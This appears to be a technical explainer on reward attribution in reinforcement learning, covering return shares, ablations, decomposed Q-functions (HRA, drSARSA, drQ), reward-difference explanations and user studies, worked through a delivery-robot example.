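# Reward attribution and counterfactual ablation: finding out which reward terms drive an agent's performance

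## What it means for a reward term to drive performance

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it a high numerical score, the *reward*. Everything the agent acts on is its *environment*. Researchers train robots, game-playing programs and language models this way. The designer specifies the task through the reward, which is often a sum of several signals, such as points for finishing the job, fewer points for getting closer to finishing, and deductions for damage or wasted motion. When the trained agent does something well, badly or oddly, the designer wants to know which signal caused it.

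*Reward attribution* covers every way of tracing an agent's behaviour to reward signals. *Counterfactual ablation* is one such method, which removes a signal and measures what changes. Ablation and other attribution methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same signal, partly because "which signal matters?" can mean several different things.

### Agents, policies and returns

Time runs in steps. At step t the agent observes the state of its environment, sₜ, takes an action aₜ and receives a reward rₜ. Its *policy* is the rule by which it acts: for each state, a probability for each available action. Training changes the policy so as to raise the *return*, which is the sum of rewards from the present step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

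Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a γ below 1 keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite even if the interaction never ends, and encourages the agent to reach rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17.

The *Q-function* attaches a value to each action in each state:

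Q(s, a) = the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the agent's policy from then on.

An agent with good estimates of Q can choose the action with the highest value. Many training algorithms alternate between estimating Q for the current policy and moving the policy towards actions with higher estimates. A Q-value is a forecast based on the agent continuing to follow its current policy after the action, so the same action can have a different value if the agent's later behaviour changes.

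### Why rewards have several terms

A *composite reward* is a weighted sum of separate signals, which MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write as

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a)

Each signal Rᵢ is a *reward term* (some papers say component or reward type), and wᵢ is its weight. A term can be any function of the state and action, so a sum of terms can describe a wide range of rewards. In Lunar Lander, a standard test problem where an agent lands a simulated spacecraft, the reward has terms for landing, crashing, main and side engine use, and the craft's angle, position, speed and leg contact. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, give the example of an agent trained to play the video game Dota 2, whose reward summed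 more than ten quantities, including net worth, kills, deaths and assists.

Designers add reward terms mainly because the outcome they want comes too rarely to learn from. If the reward is zero at almost every step, the agent gets feedback only when it succeeds by chance. In *FlowDPG* (2026), a robot arm opens a small case, handles the pods inside, closes the case and puts it down. Its reward combines continuous progress, a bonus for each completed stage and a bonus at the end. Without the progress term, the reward is constant within a stage, and the agent's estimates barely favour one movement over another. Without the stage bonus, the estimates do little to favour finishing a stage over hovering near its end. With only the final bonus, an unopened case and one the arm has closed again earn the same reward, and the policy often skipped the pods and put the case straight down.

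Rewarding steps towards a goal, or *reward shaping*, has known hazards. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a soccer agent that earns points for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of playing to win. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on training driving agents and judged that 13 of them used shaping, for instance to keep the car near the centre of its lane or to stop it changing lanes. They point out that a penalty on lane changes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

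Shaping terms of the form F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) avoid the problem. Here s′ is the next state and Φ is the designer's own score for how promising a state is. In the discounted sum of these terms over an episode, every Φ cancels except those for the first and last states. If Φ is zero in the final state, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and not on what the agent does. The best policy therefore stays the same, although the agent may find it sooner.

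Other terms limit how the agent does the job. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) trains robots to grasp cups and screw in lightbulbs with a reward for success plus light penalties, shared by all tasks, on fast joint movement and abrupt changes of action. Rewards for language models often include a term for giving the answer in the required format. Leaving such terms out can harm training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of reinforcement learning on language models, describes a run that kept only the score for answer accuracy, and the model collapsed into calling its tools repeatedly.

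### Measuring performance apart from the reward

The training reward includes many terms that aid learning or restrain behavior, so a high total is weak evidence that the agent does its task well. The designer also needs a *performance measure*, a score for the outcome that matters. Knox and colleagues define one as a function that ranks all policies by giving each a single number. They advise designers to keep the true reward separate from any shaping reward and to report the return on both, because shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach.

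*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) puts the separation into practice by training agents on nine flawed rewards in four environments and scoring them on the true reward. One kind of flaw is misweighting, where the designer has the right terms in the wrong proportions, such as commuting time and acceleration in a traffic problem. Terms can also be missing. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer called Alice rewards her robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths, but never thinks of lava, and the robot drives into it. Dividing her reward among its terms could not have revealed the problem, because none of them covered lava, but a separate count of surviving robots would have.

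When an ablation removes reward terms, performance has to be measured separately from reward. Removing a penalty raises the total reward an agent can earn, regardless of how its behaviour changes. Comparing two agents with different rewards therefore requires a common measure, which neither reward can provide. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* uses the same success condition in the reward and the evaluation for its robot tasks, but the full reward still differs from the evaluation measure because it includes penalties.

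### A delivery robot with four terms

For example, a delivery robot with one parcel can take the street, take a path, or stay where it is. Its reward has four terms. The delivery term rewards any parcel that arrives, damaged or not. The time term penalizes slow trips, and the safety term penalizes collisions. The uptime bonus rewards the robot for being switched on. The figures below are expected returns with the weights already included, and the performance measure is the expected number of undamaged deliveries per trip.

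| Option | Delivery | Time | Safety | Uptime bonus | Total | Undamaged deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 10 | −2 | −6 | 20 | 22 | 0.6 |
| Path | 10 | −5 | −1 | 20 | 24 | 0.9 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The robot takes the option with the highest total. If options tie, it prefers staying put over taking the street, and the street over the path. Trained on the full reward, it takes the path, earns 24 points and makes 0.9 undamaged deliveries.

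A bonus of 20 is twice the reward of 10 for the delivery. It equals the discounted value of one point per step received indefinitely at γ = 0.95, since 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20.

### Four questions about one term

Someone who asks which of the four terms matters may want to know how much reward each one produced, or what each contributed to a particular decision. They may also want to know what the trained robot would do next if one term were removed from its estimates, or how well a robot would perform if it were trained without that term.

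Payout is the easiest to find because it only requires a log of each term's reward. A term's *return share* is its fraction of the total reward collected. On the path, the uptime bonus has a share of 20/24, or 83%, delivery 42%, time −21% and safety −4%. The positive shares add up to more than 100% because the penalties have negative shares, which makes the figures awkward to read. A designer who ranked the terms' importance by these shares would put the uptime bonus far ahead and hardly notice safety.

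A reward term contributes to a decision only if it gives one alternative more reward than another. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of a racing agent that swerves. Its overall Q-value does not show whether it swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid an obstacle. When the robot chooses between the path and the street, the delivery and uptime terms are the same for both. The path scores 5 points higher on safety and 3 points lower on time, so the robot chooses it by a margin of 2. When the alternative is staying put, the robot chooses the path because of the delivery term. The uptime bonus affects neither comparison. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the same point with a three-term agent in which one term contributes a large value but has little effect on the choice, because the agent receives much of that value whatever it does.

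*Fixed-policy removal* drops a term from the trained robot's estimates without further training. Without the safety term, the estimates are 28 for the street and 25 for the path, so the robot's next move would be onto the street. This takes little computation, but it relies on the assumption built into every Q-value that later behaviour stays as it was. MacGlashan and colleagues list this as one of the limits of their own method, since estimates made under one learned policy do not show what to expect once training has adapted the policy to new weights.

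The assumption does no harm here because the robot makes only one choice. But suppose the street had a crossing where the robot could either wait or dash across, and the time charge had taught it to dash. Its estimate of −6 for safety on the street would then include the risks of dashing. A robot trained without the time charge might wait at the crossing and be much safer on the street, but recalculating from the old estimates would not reveal this.

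Measuring how an agent performs when trained without the term requires training a new agent, which is called a *retraining ablation*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an ablation as a controlled experiment that isolates one component while holding the rest fixed, and distinguishes it from sensitivity analysis, which varies a setting such as a reward weight instead of removing something. In a recent example from language models, *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) retrains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with each of five reward terms set to zero in turn, and scores the results on tool-use benchmarks that are separate from the reward. Removing the term for tool-argument quality lowered the score on one benchmark by 4.2 points and raised it on another, so even a retraining ablation can't show whether a term helps performance until the designer has chosen how to measure it.

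For the robot, the four retraining ablations need only arithmetic, provided that training always finds the best option.

| Term removed | Street | Path | Stay | Robot's choice | Undamaged deliveries | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 24 | 20 | Path | 0.9 | – |
| Delivery | 12 | 14 | 20 | Stay | 0 | 0.9 |
| Time | 24 | 29 | 20 | Path | 0.9 | 0 |
| Safety | 28 | 25 | 20 | Street | 0.6 | 0.3 |
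| Uptime bonus | 2 | 4 | 0 | Path | 0.9 | 0 |

The uptime bonus supplied 20 of the 24 points, but removing it doesn't change how the three options rank, because it added the same amount to each. That equality depends on the robot's surroundings as much as on the reward. If a collision could switch the robot off, the bonus would add fewer points on the street than on the path, and would act as a second safety term.

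Safety shows the opposite mismatch. It contributes only −1 to the robot's reward, the smallest amount of any term, yet a robot trained without it goes down the street and makes a third fewer undamaged deliveries. The contribution is small because the term keeps the robot off the street, where the penalty would have been −6. Halving the term's weight is enough to change the robot's choice, since the street then scores 25 and the path 24.5. A designer who judged by training reward would conclude that removing the term had improved the robot, because its score rises from 24 to 28.

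The robot's time penalty is five times its safety penalty, but removing the time penalty doesn't change the robot's choice. The time penalty favors the street, so without it the path's lead over the street grows from 2 points to 5.

Without the delivery reward, moving brings the robot only penalties, so it stays parked. Something similar happened in *I2C-GRPO* (2026), which trains a language-model system to sort alerts about denial-of-service attacks. When the main reward was removed, the remaining bonuses for format and for asking questions mostly rewarded the model for asking questions, and its accuracy collapsed. The paper cautions that this shows little beyond the need for some reward that distinguishes good steps from bad ones. The same caution applies to the robot, because the delivery reward gets it moving but is 10 on either route, which gives it no reason to choose the path.

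The proviso about training matters more outside the example. Like the uptime bonus, a shaping term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) adds the same total whatever the agent does. An ideal learner would therefore reach the same policy without it, but a real learner may need it to find that policy. So a retraining ablation measures how a term affects a particular training process as well as how it changes the ranking of options.

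The methods divide along the same lines. Logs of reward by term show how much reward the agent received from each term. Explaining a decision requires learning a separate Q-function for each term, called a *component Q-function*, and comparing two actions term by term. Fixed-policy removal and measures of a term's influence on the agent's next policy update both describe the trained agent with the term dropped. Only retraining shows how well an agent performs after learning without the term, and when the effect of one term depends on which others are present, dividing credit among them requires retraining many agents. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. None of these categories covers the performance of an agent trained on a different reward. An explanation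 in words, whether written by a person or a language model, may make any of the four kinds of claim, and it has to be tested with a method that fits that claim.

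## Splitting an agent's value estimates by reward term

A Q-value combines all the reward an agent expects after an action into one number, so it doesn't show how much each reward term contributes. When the reward is a sum of terms, the agent can learn a separate Q-function for each one. These separate values add up to the overall Q-value, and comparing them for two actions shows which terms favour which action. The comparison is unreliable if the values are inaccurate, and some learning methods produce values that no policy could achieve.

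### Why the split is exact

Suppose the reward at step t is the sum r₁,ₜ + r₂,ₜ + … + rₘ,ₜ, with the weights already included. The return adds these rewards over time, so summing each term over time and then summing the terms gives the same total. The expected value of a sum is likewise the sum of the expected values. For any fixed policy, it follows that

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₘ(s, a)

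Each Qᵢ is a component Q-function, the expected discounted reward from term i alone when the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The equation holds for any policy, even if the terms are not independent, as long as every component is defined for the same policy.

The delivery robot shows what goes wrong if each term's value assumes the best option for that term alone. Suppose the robot has to load its parcel before it chooses between the street, the path and staying put. Loading itself earns no reward, and for simplicity γ is 1. The trained robot then takes the path, so the component values of loading are 10 for delivery, −5 for time, −1 for safety and 20 for uptime, or 24 in total. If each term had its own best option instead, delivery would be worth 10 on either route, time and safety would be worth 0 if the robot stayed put, and uptime would be worth 20 with any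 option. These values add up to 30, which the robot can never earn because it can't both deliver the parcel and stay put.

The same happens whenever no single action is best for every term. The sum of the terms' separate maximums is then larger than the maximum of their sum.

### From faster learning to explanation

Researchers first split Q-functions to make learning easier. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, divided an agent into subagents that each learned a Q-function for their own reward. A central arbitrator added up the subagents' Q-values for each action and took the action with the highest sum. In some tasks a subagent could ignore much of the state, so it had a smaller problem to solve.

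They also found that the agent as a whole reached the optimal policy if every subagent used SARSA, a method that evaluates the actions the agent actually takes. The agent's overall behaviour was suboptimal if each subagent instead learned from its own reward with Q-learning, which assumes the best available next action.

In 2017, van Seijen and colleagues used separate Q-learning for each reward term in their Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA), a technique for faster learning that improved performance in the video game Pacman. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) explains that a single reward term usually depends on only some features of the state, so a neural network can approximate its Q-function more easily.

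Researchers began using component values as explanations a year later. In *Explaining Deep Adaptive Programs via Reward Decomposition*, Erwig, Fern and colleagues studied programs in which the programmer leaves some choices for reinforcement learning to make. They asked programmers to label each reward with a type, and trained the program with Russell and Zimdars's SARSA method so that it learned a value for each type. Juozapaitis and colleagues then compared the available learning methods and judged both HRA and SARSA unsuitable for explanation. They adapted a third method from research on teams of agents, replacing team members with reward terms, and called it decomposed reward Q-learning, or drQ.

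### Which next action each method assumes

All three methods learn from single steps of experience. After the agent takes action aₜ in state sₜ, receives reward rᵢ,ₜ from term i and arrives in state sₜ₊₁, the component for that term changes as follows:

Qᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) + α [rᵢ,ₜ + γQᵢ(sₜ₊₁, a′)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards the target in square brackets. The target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next if the agent takes action a′, and the methods differ only in which a′ they assume.

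- HRA assumes the action with the highest Qᵢ, which is the best action for term i alone.
- drSARSA, the SARSA version for several terms, assumes the action that the agent really takes next, including any random action it takes in order to explore.
- drQ assumes the action with the highest sum Q₁ + Q₂ + … + Qₘ, and uses that one action for every term.

The table gives the values each method would eventually assign to loading the parcel. The drSARSA values are for a robot that explores by choosing at random among its three options 30% of the time, so it takes the path 80% of the time and each of the other two options 10% of the time.

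| Method | Delivery | Time | Safety | Uptime | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRA | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| drSARSA | 9 | −4.2 | −1.4 | 20 | 23.4 |
| drQ | 10 | −5 | −1 | 20 | 24 |

HRA's total is 30, which no policy can earn. This error can also change the agent's behaviour. If the robot could hand the parcel to another robot for a guaranteed 26 points, an HRA agent would refuse because it expects 30, and would then earn 24. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that HRA generally overestimates Q-values and that its policy can be arbitrarily bad even after unlimited training. Even when the policy is good, the component values don't describe it, because each one assumes that the agent will pursue only one reward term from then on.

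The drSARSA values describe the policy the agent actually follows in training, which includes exploration. Designers usually switch exploration off afterwards, so the safety value of −1.4 includes collisions on a street that the finished robot never takes. Exploring less during training would shrink this error, but the agent would learn little about actions it rarely tries. Explaining why the robot chooses the path over the street requires a good estimate of the street's value.

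drQ learns values for the policy the agent will follow once it stops exploring, even if the agent explores heavily during training. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each component converges to its correct value under the optimal policy if the usual conditions for Q-learning hold, namely that the agent keeps updating every action in every state and the learning rate falls neither too fast nor too slowly.

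Every term's drQ update uses the same next action, the one that maximises the sum of the estimates. Adding up the updates for all the terms therefore gives the ordinary Q-learning update for the whole reward, so the total converges by known results. The components need a new argument because convergence proofs normally rely on updates that bring any two sets of estimates closer together, and drQ's component updates don't appear to do this early in training. A small change in one term's estimate can change the best overall action and push another term's estimate in a different direction. Juozapaitis and colleagues show that the component updates do bring estimates closer together after a finite number of steps. Roughly, once the totals are accurate enough, the best action in each state stops changing, and each component's updates then only evaluate a fixed policy.

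When two options tie, the component values depend on how the agent breaks the tie, even though the overall Q-value doesn't. If the designer cut the weight on safety to 0.6 of its present value, the street and the path would both total 24.4, but the time value of loading would be −2 for a robot that took the street and −5 for one that took the path.

The proof also covers only agents that store a separate number for every state and action. For larger problems, Juozapaitis and colleagues combined the same rule with DQN, a standard way of training neural networks to estimate Q-values. The result, drDQN, gives each term its own network, though the networks may share their early layers. drDQN has no comparable guarantee, so its component values need checking.

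### Checking the components against exact values

An exact check is possible in CliffWorld, a small grid. Its cells can contain cliffs (−10), gold bars (+10), a monster (a penalty) or treasure, and each of these four has its own reward term. The upper treasure is worth 1 and the lower one 15. The episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. The best policy goes around the cliffs, avoids the monster and takes the lower treasure.

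Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents with neural-network versions of HRA, drSARSA and drQ, the last two called drDSARSA and drDQN. At successive points in training, they took the policy each agent would follow without exploring, calculated that policy's exact component values from the rules of the grid, and measured the average gap between these and the learned values. They averaged the results over five runs. The drDSARSA and drDQN agents learned the optimal policy, and the error in their component values fell almost to zero. The HRA agent's error stayed large, and it failed the task.

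The components also showed why. In the cell directly below the treasure, the HRA agent moved right, into a wall, and stayed there until the episode ran out. Moving up would have taken the treasure and ended the episode. HRA estimated the treasure's value about correctly, but for every move that kept the episode going it added the value of gold among the cliffs. Each component's value was estimated as if the agent would go for that component's reward, so the sum included both the gold and the treasure. Staying in the cell therefore always had a higher estimated value than taking the treasure, and the agent never collected the treasure or the gold.

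In CliffWorld, drSARSA's values came out close to those of the finished policy, so its weakness didn't show. The weakness appeared in a strategy game that other researchers used to test explanations on people.

### Comparing two actions

The component values of one action can't explain a choice on their own, since a term such as the uptime bonus may be worth just as much under the alternative. Erwig and colleagues therefore introduced the reward difference explanation, or RDX, which subtracts the component values of one action from those of the other:

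Δᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) = Qᵢ(s, a₁) − Qᵢ(s, a₂)

A positive Δᵢ is a reason for preferring a₁, and a negative one is a reason for preferring a₂. The Δᵢ values add up to the difference between the overall Q-values of a₁ and a₂. A bar chart with one bar per term shows them clearly for four terms but less clearly for twenty.

The minimal sufficient explanation, or MSX, shortens the list. It starts from the total disadvantage of the chosen action:

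d = the sum of |Δᵢ| over all terms with Δᵢ < 0

MSX⁺ is the smallest set of terms whose differences add up to more than d. Adding the advantages from largest to smallest until the total exceeds d gives this set. These terms outweigh all the disadvantages combined, so they are enough to justify the choice without the remaining advantages.

Juozapaitis and colleagues added a second set, MSX⁻, which shows why all the terms in MSX⁺ are needed. Let v be the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest of them:

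v = (sum of Δᵢ over MSX⁺) − (smallest Δᵢ in MSX⁺)

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages whose combined size is greater than v. If several sets are equally small, MSX⁻ is the one with the largest total.

For the robot's choice of the path, the calculation gives:

| Path compared with | Delivery | Time | Safety | Uptime | Sum | MSX⁺ | MSX⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 0 | −3 | +5 | 0 | +2 | Safety | Time |
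| Staying put | +10 | −5 | −1 | 0 | +4 | Delivery | Time |

The disadvantage compared with the street is 3, and safety alone outweighs it. Compared with staying put, the disadvantage is 6, and delivery alone outweighs it. Time is the critical drawback in both cases, because v is always zero when MSX⁺ contains a single term, and MSX⁻ is then just the largest disadvantage.

To see what MSX⁻ adds in a harder comparison, suppose there were also a tunnel, quick but prone to flooding, with component values of 7 for delivery, 0 for time, −5 for safety and 20 for uptime. The path is 3 better than the tunnel on delivery, 4 better on safety and 5 worse on time. Neither advantage alone outweighs the time disadvantage, so MSX⁺ contains both. Leaving out the smaller advantage gives v = 4, which is less than the time disadvantage of 5. MSX⁻ therefore consists of time, the drawback that makes both advantages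 necessary.

Erwig and colleagues tested how much shorter these explanations are in a game where an agent has 100 steps to gather fruit from a grid without being hit by lightning. Each fruit location had its own reward term and lightning had another, nine in all. In one position the agent moved right rather than up. The four terms against moving right totalled −0.20 and the three largest in its favour totalled 0.22, so three fruits were enough to justify the choice. When moving right was compared with moving left, one fruit worth 0.14 outweighed losses of about 0.12. Over all pairs of actions under an optimal policy, a single term was enough in the vast majority of cases. This is good evidence that the explanations are short in this game, where most terms stand for one fruit in one place. The experiment didn't test whether people understand the explanations or whether the explanations predict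 what would happen if a term were missing.

MSX⁺ identifies reward terms that are sufficient to support a choice, but those terms may not be necessary. Suppose one action beats another by 6 on delivery and 5 on safety and loses by 4 on time. MSX⁺ contains only delivery, since 6 exceeds 4. But if the designer dropped delivery from the estimates, the action would still win by 1, because its advantage on safety exceeds its disadvantage on time. Finding the necessary terms takes a separate calculation, which compares each term's Δᵢ with the sum of all the differences. Dropping a term reverses the preference between two actions only if its Δᵢ is larger than that sum. In the choice between the path and the street, safety's Δᵢ of 5 is larger than the path's total lead of 2, so dropping safety would reverse the preference.

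The robot's choice of the path has two correct explanations because the answer depends on which alternative the path is compared with. An earlier type of sufficient explanation, from research on automated planning, avoided this ambiguity by showing in a single explanation that the chosen action was better than every alternative. Erwig and colleagues note that such explanations are often much longer, because an action can be better than each alternative for a different reason.

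### What the comparisons revealed in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues used these charts on Lunar Lander. The drDQN and drDSARSA agents learned to land consistently, but their decisions depended almost entirely on the shaping terms. The crash and landing rewards hardly affected most decisions, even close to the landing pad, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most. There, the MSX for firing the main engine consisted of the terms for velocity and distance from the pad.

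This is a useful warning to the designer that the agent may be pursuing the hints instead of the goal, but it doesn't show that the landing reward is unnecessary. The agent in the chart can already land, and its available actions may all lead to about the same chance of a safe landing.

The opposite error is possible with shaping terms of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which add the same total whatever the agent does. Such a term has the same component value for every action, so its RDX bar is exactly zero, even if an agent trained without it would never find the goal. The large shaping bars in Lunar Lander mean either that its shaping terms don't have this property or that the learned values are inaccurate.

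HRA performed worse the longer it trained. Its agent crashed by rising out of the frame or by tipping over and falling. Just before one crash, the RDX showed that the agent rated doing nothing above firing the engine because doing nothing avoided penalties for fuel, speed and instability. HRA estimated each penalty component as if the agent would act only to avoid that penalty from then on, and crashing early is an effective way to do that.

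Splitting the values also gave the researchers a simple error check. A term that only subtracts points can't have a positive expected return, yet some of HRA's penalty components had very large positive values. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced these to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the network's parameters. Its adaptive step sizes produced small positive values early in training, which the updates amplified by feeding them back into later targets. An overall Q-value can be positive or negative, so it wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

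### Adding objects, inputs and time

A chart of reward terms doesn't show, for example, what the agent was aiming at, which part of its input mattered or when the reward would arrive. Saulières lists several works that combine component values with other kinds of explanation to fill such gaps.

A robot's single movements are hard to interpret. If several objects lie to the left of a gripper, an explanation of "move left" doesn't show which one the robot is trying to reach. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, therefore made each action a complete operation, such as picking up whatever is at a given point in a camera image. Their robot arm had to pick up coloured cubes in a set order and leave the bowls. One reward term scored colour and the other scored shape. For each term, the system learned a map of Q-values over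 the image, and it chose its next action from the sum of the maps, as drQ does.

In one scene the robot preferred a blue cube to a red one. The blue cube scored 0.557 for colour and 0.516 for shape, against 0.017 and 0.745 for the red cube, so colour decided the choice. The shape scores need more caution because both cubes earn the same immediate shape reward, so the gap must come from expected later rewards or from estimation error. Splitting the values didn't harm the robot's performance, as it made the best available choice 91% of the time over ten runs, compared with 88% for ordinary Q-learning. Lu and colleagues compared the chosen action with the best action for each term alone, which gives a systematic way of picking alternatives. They also had a language model put the charts into words, which a later section covers.

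Component values show which reward term favours an action, but not which part of the agent's input produced the value. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used heat maps to show which pixels most affected each component in Gopher, a video game where a farmer earns 0.8 for hitting a gopher and 0.15 for filling a hole. The heat map for the hole-filling term highlighted the scoreboard, which can't be the reason for filling a hole because it changes as a result of filling one.

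To solve this, they train a mask (a filter that keeps only part of the input) for each reward term. Training favors masks that keep enough information to predict the term, leave out as much as possible and overlap little with one another. In Gopher, an agent that saw only the masked input chose the same action as with the full input 85% of the time. In Ms. Pacman it did so 66% of the time, so the masks lost something that mattered in about a third of decisions. The reward terms in Ms. Pacman affect each other, because eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible, and Lu and colleagues list interdependent rewards as a limitation of the method.

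Timing is missing from an ordinary chart as well. A component value of −6 for safety could stand for one likely collision at the first corner or many small risks along the way. Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split the Q-value by time step:

Q(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γO₁(s, a) + γ²O₂(s, a) + …

Here Oₕ is the reward the agent expects exactly h steps after the action. Each Oₕ can also be split by reward term, which gives a table of the expected reward from each term at each time step. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) similarly has the agent predict each of its next N rewards.

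Ruggeri and colleagues trained a simulated taxi to collect a passenger without running out of fuel. It earned 10 for a pickup and 20 for a drop-off, and lost 1 for each move and 100 if it ran out of fuel. Traffic blocked one move in ten. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi went straight for the passenger and would probably finish in nine or ten steps, with some risk of running out at step 10. With 9 units, it refuelled first and would probably not pick up the passenger until step 18 or later. A designer who considered the risk at 10 units too high could see from the chart that the penalty for running out of fuel needed to be larger.

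They also compared their predictions with exact values, averaging over ten runs. The mean squared errors for the probabilities of future events were below 0.001. The largest single errors were much bigger, and they were usually worst for actions the taxi didn't choose, reaching 0.78 for the probability of a move. A comparison of two actions always involves one the agent didn't choose, so it relies on these estimates. The average error therefore makes individual explanations look more reliable than they are.

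### Whether the charts help people understand an agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested the charts on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken a course in AI. The participants watched an agent play a simplified strategy game, where it had to attack one of four areas each turn. The agent's six reward terms covered damaging and destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities.

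There were four groups of participants. One saw only the game. The second also saw heat maps of the inputs that most affected the agent's estimates, the third saw bars for the component values of each action instead, and the fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, then saw its choice and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of correct concepts.

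The group that saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group that saw only the game (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars scored higher than those who had not (p = 0.012), while the benefit of heat maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

The reward bars helped people describe the agent's general aims more reliably than they helped them predict its next move. Prediction accuracy varied greatly between decisions, and no group improved during the session. At one decision, where the agent's own health was the key factor, everyone who had seen only the reward bars predicted wrongly. At three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some participants with both explanations complained that there was too much to take in, and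 that group ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

The game also showed the weakness of drSARSA in practice. The trained agent never seemed to attack its own side unless it had no other option, but its bars showed large expected losses from friendly damage even for many attacks on enemies. Anderson and colleagues had trained it with SARSA and random exploration, so its value estimates included damage from accidental attacks on friends, which stopped once training ended. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia". All eight had seen the reward bars and read them correctly, although the bars forecast the trained agent's losses incorrectly.

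Septon and colleagues ran two larger online studies, one using a motorway driving game and the other Pacman. After screening, they had 127 participants for the driving game and 159 for Pacman. They trained several agents with different priorities in each game. For example, one driving agent was rewarded most for speeding up and less for changing lanes, while another was rewarded most for keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of reward terms, participants judged which one the agent prioritised, or whether it favoured neither.

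Half the conditions included reward bars, which show the value of each component. Participants saw either moments of play where the agent's choice mattered a lot or a random sample. Reward bars improved the proportion of correct answers in both games. With randomly sampled moments, they had a significant effect in the driving game (p = 0.014) and a stronger one in Pacman (p < 0.001). Choosing important moments helped on its own only in Pacman, and overall it did not significantly improve on the bars alone. Some comparisons remained hard even with both aids. For the driving agent that earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, participants with both were right 55% of the time, against 18% for those with neither.

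The design leaves some doubt about how much of the gain came from understanding the agent. Participants with bars saw still images, while those without saw short videos, so the bars weren't the only difference between the conditions. In Pacman, the researchers also decided which preferences were correct partly by looking at the agents' Q-values, which the bars displayed, so the task partly measured how well people could read the answer from a chart. For example, one participant explained that the graph clearly showed a preference for normal pills.

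Another problem is that HRA's component values don't accurately predict the reward the agent will collect from each term, although they do affect its decisions because it acts on their sum. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA and argued that component values reflect the agent's true policy because the agent learns them during training, but CliffWorld is a counterexample.

Both studies measured how well people understood a finished agent, and neither tested what an agent would do if it had trained without one of its reward terms. In the Pacman study, participants who were shown bars saw them only for the action the agent chose, so they couldn't compare them with the bars for other actions. For the delivery robot, such a chart would be as misleading as the return shares, even to people who read it correctly, because it would show a tall bar for uptime and a barely visible one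 for safety.

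## Measuring how strongly each term pulls on decisions and updates

Comparing actions term by term requires picking two actions, but a walking robot chooses its motor commands from a continuous range. MacGlashan and colleagues instead measure a term's *influence*, which is how far the agent's next action would shift if that term were removed from its estimates. This gives one number per term at each moment, which a designer can track throughout training. However, calculating influence requires a Q-function, and one common method of training language models doesn't use one. With that method, a term's pull appears in the training update itself.

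### Component values for continuous actions

drQ finds the best action by comparing the totals for all of them, which is impossible when there are infinitely many. *Actor-critic* methods train two networks instead. The critic estimates Q-values, the actor chooses actions, and training shifts the actor's choices in whatever direction raises the critic's estimate. MacGlashan and colleagues split the critic by giving it one output per reward term. Each output learns from its own term, and the actor improves on the weighted sum of the outputs. Since the weights enter only in this sum, the designer can change a weight during training without redefining what each output has to predict.

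They applied the idea to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and named the result SAC-D. SAC pays the agent a bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of its policy, so that it doesn't settle on one behaviour too early. SAC-D treats this bonus as one more reward term with its own output:

rₘ₊₁ = −γα log π(a′|s′)

Here a′ is the action the policy samples in the next state, π(a′|s′) is the probability the policy assigns to it, and α scales the bonus. The bonus is larger for less probable actions.

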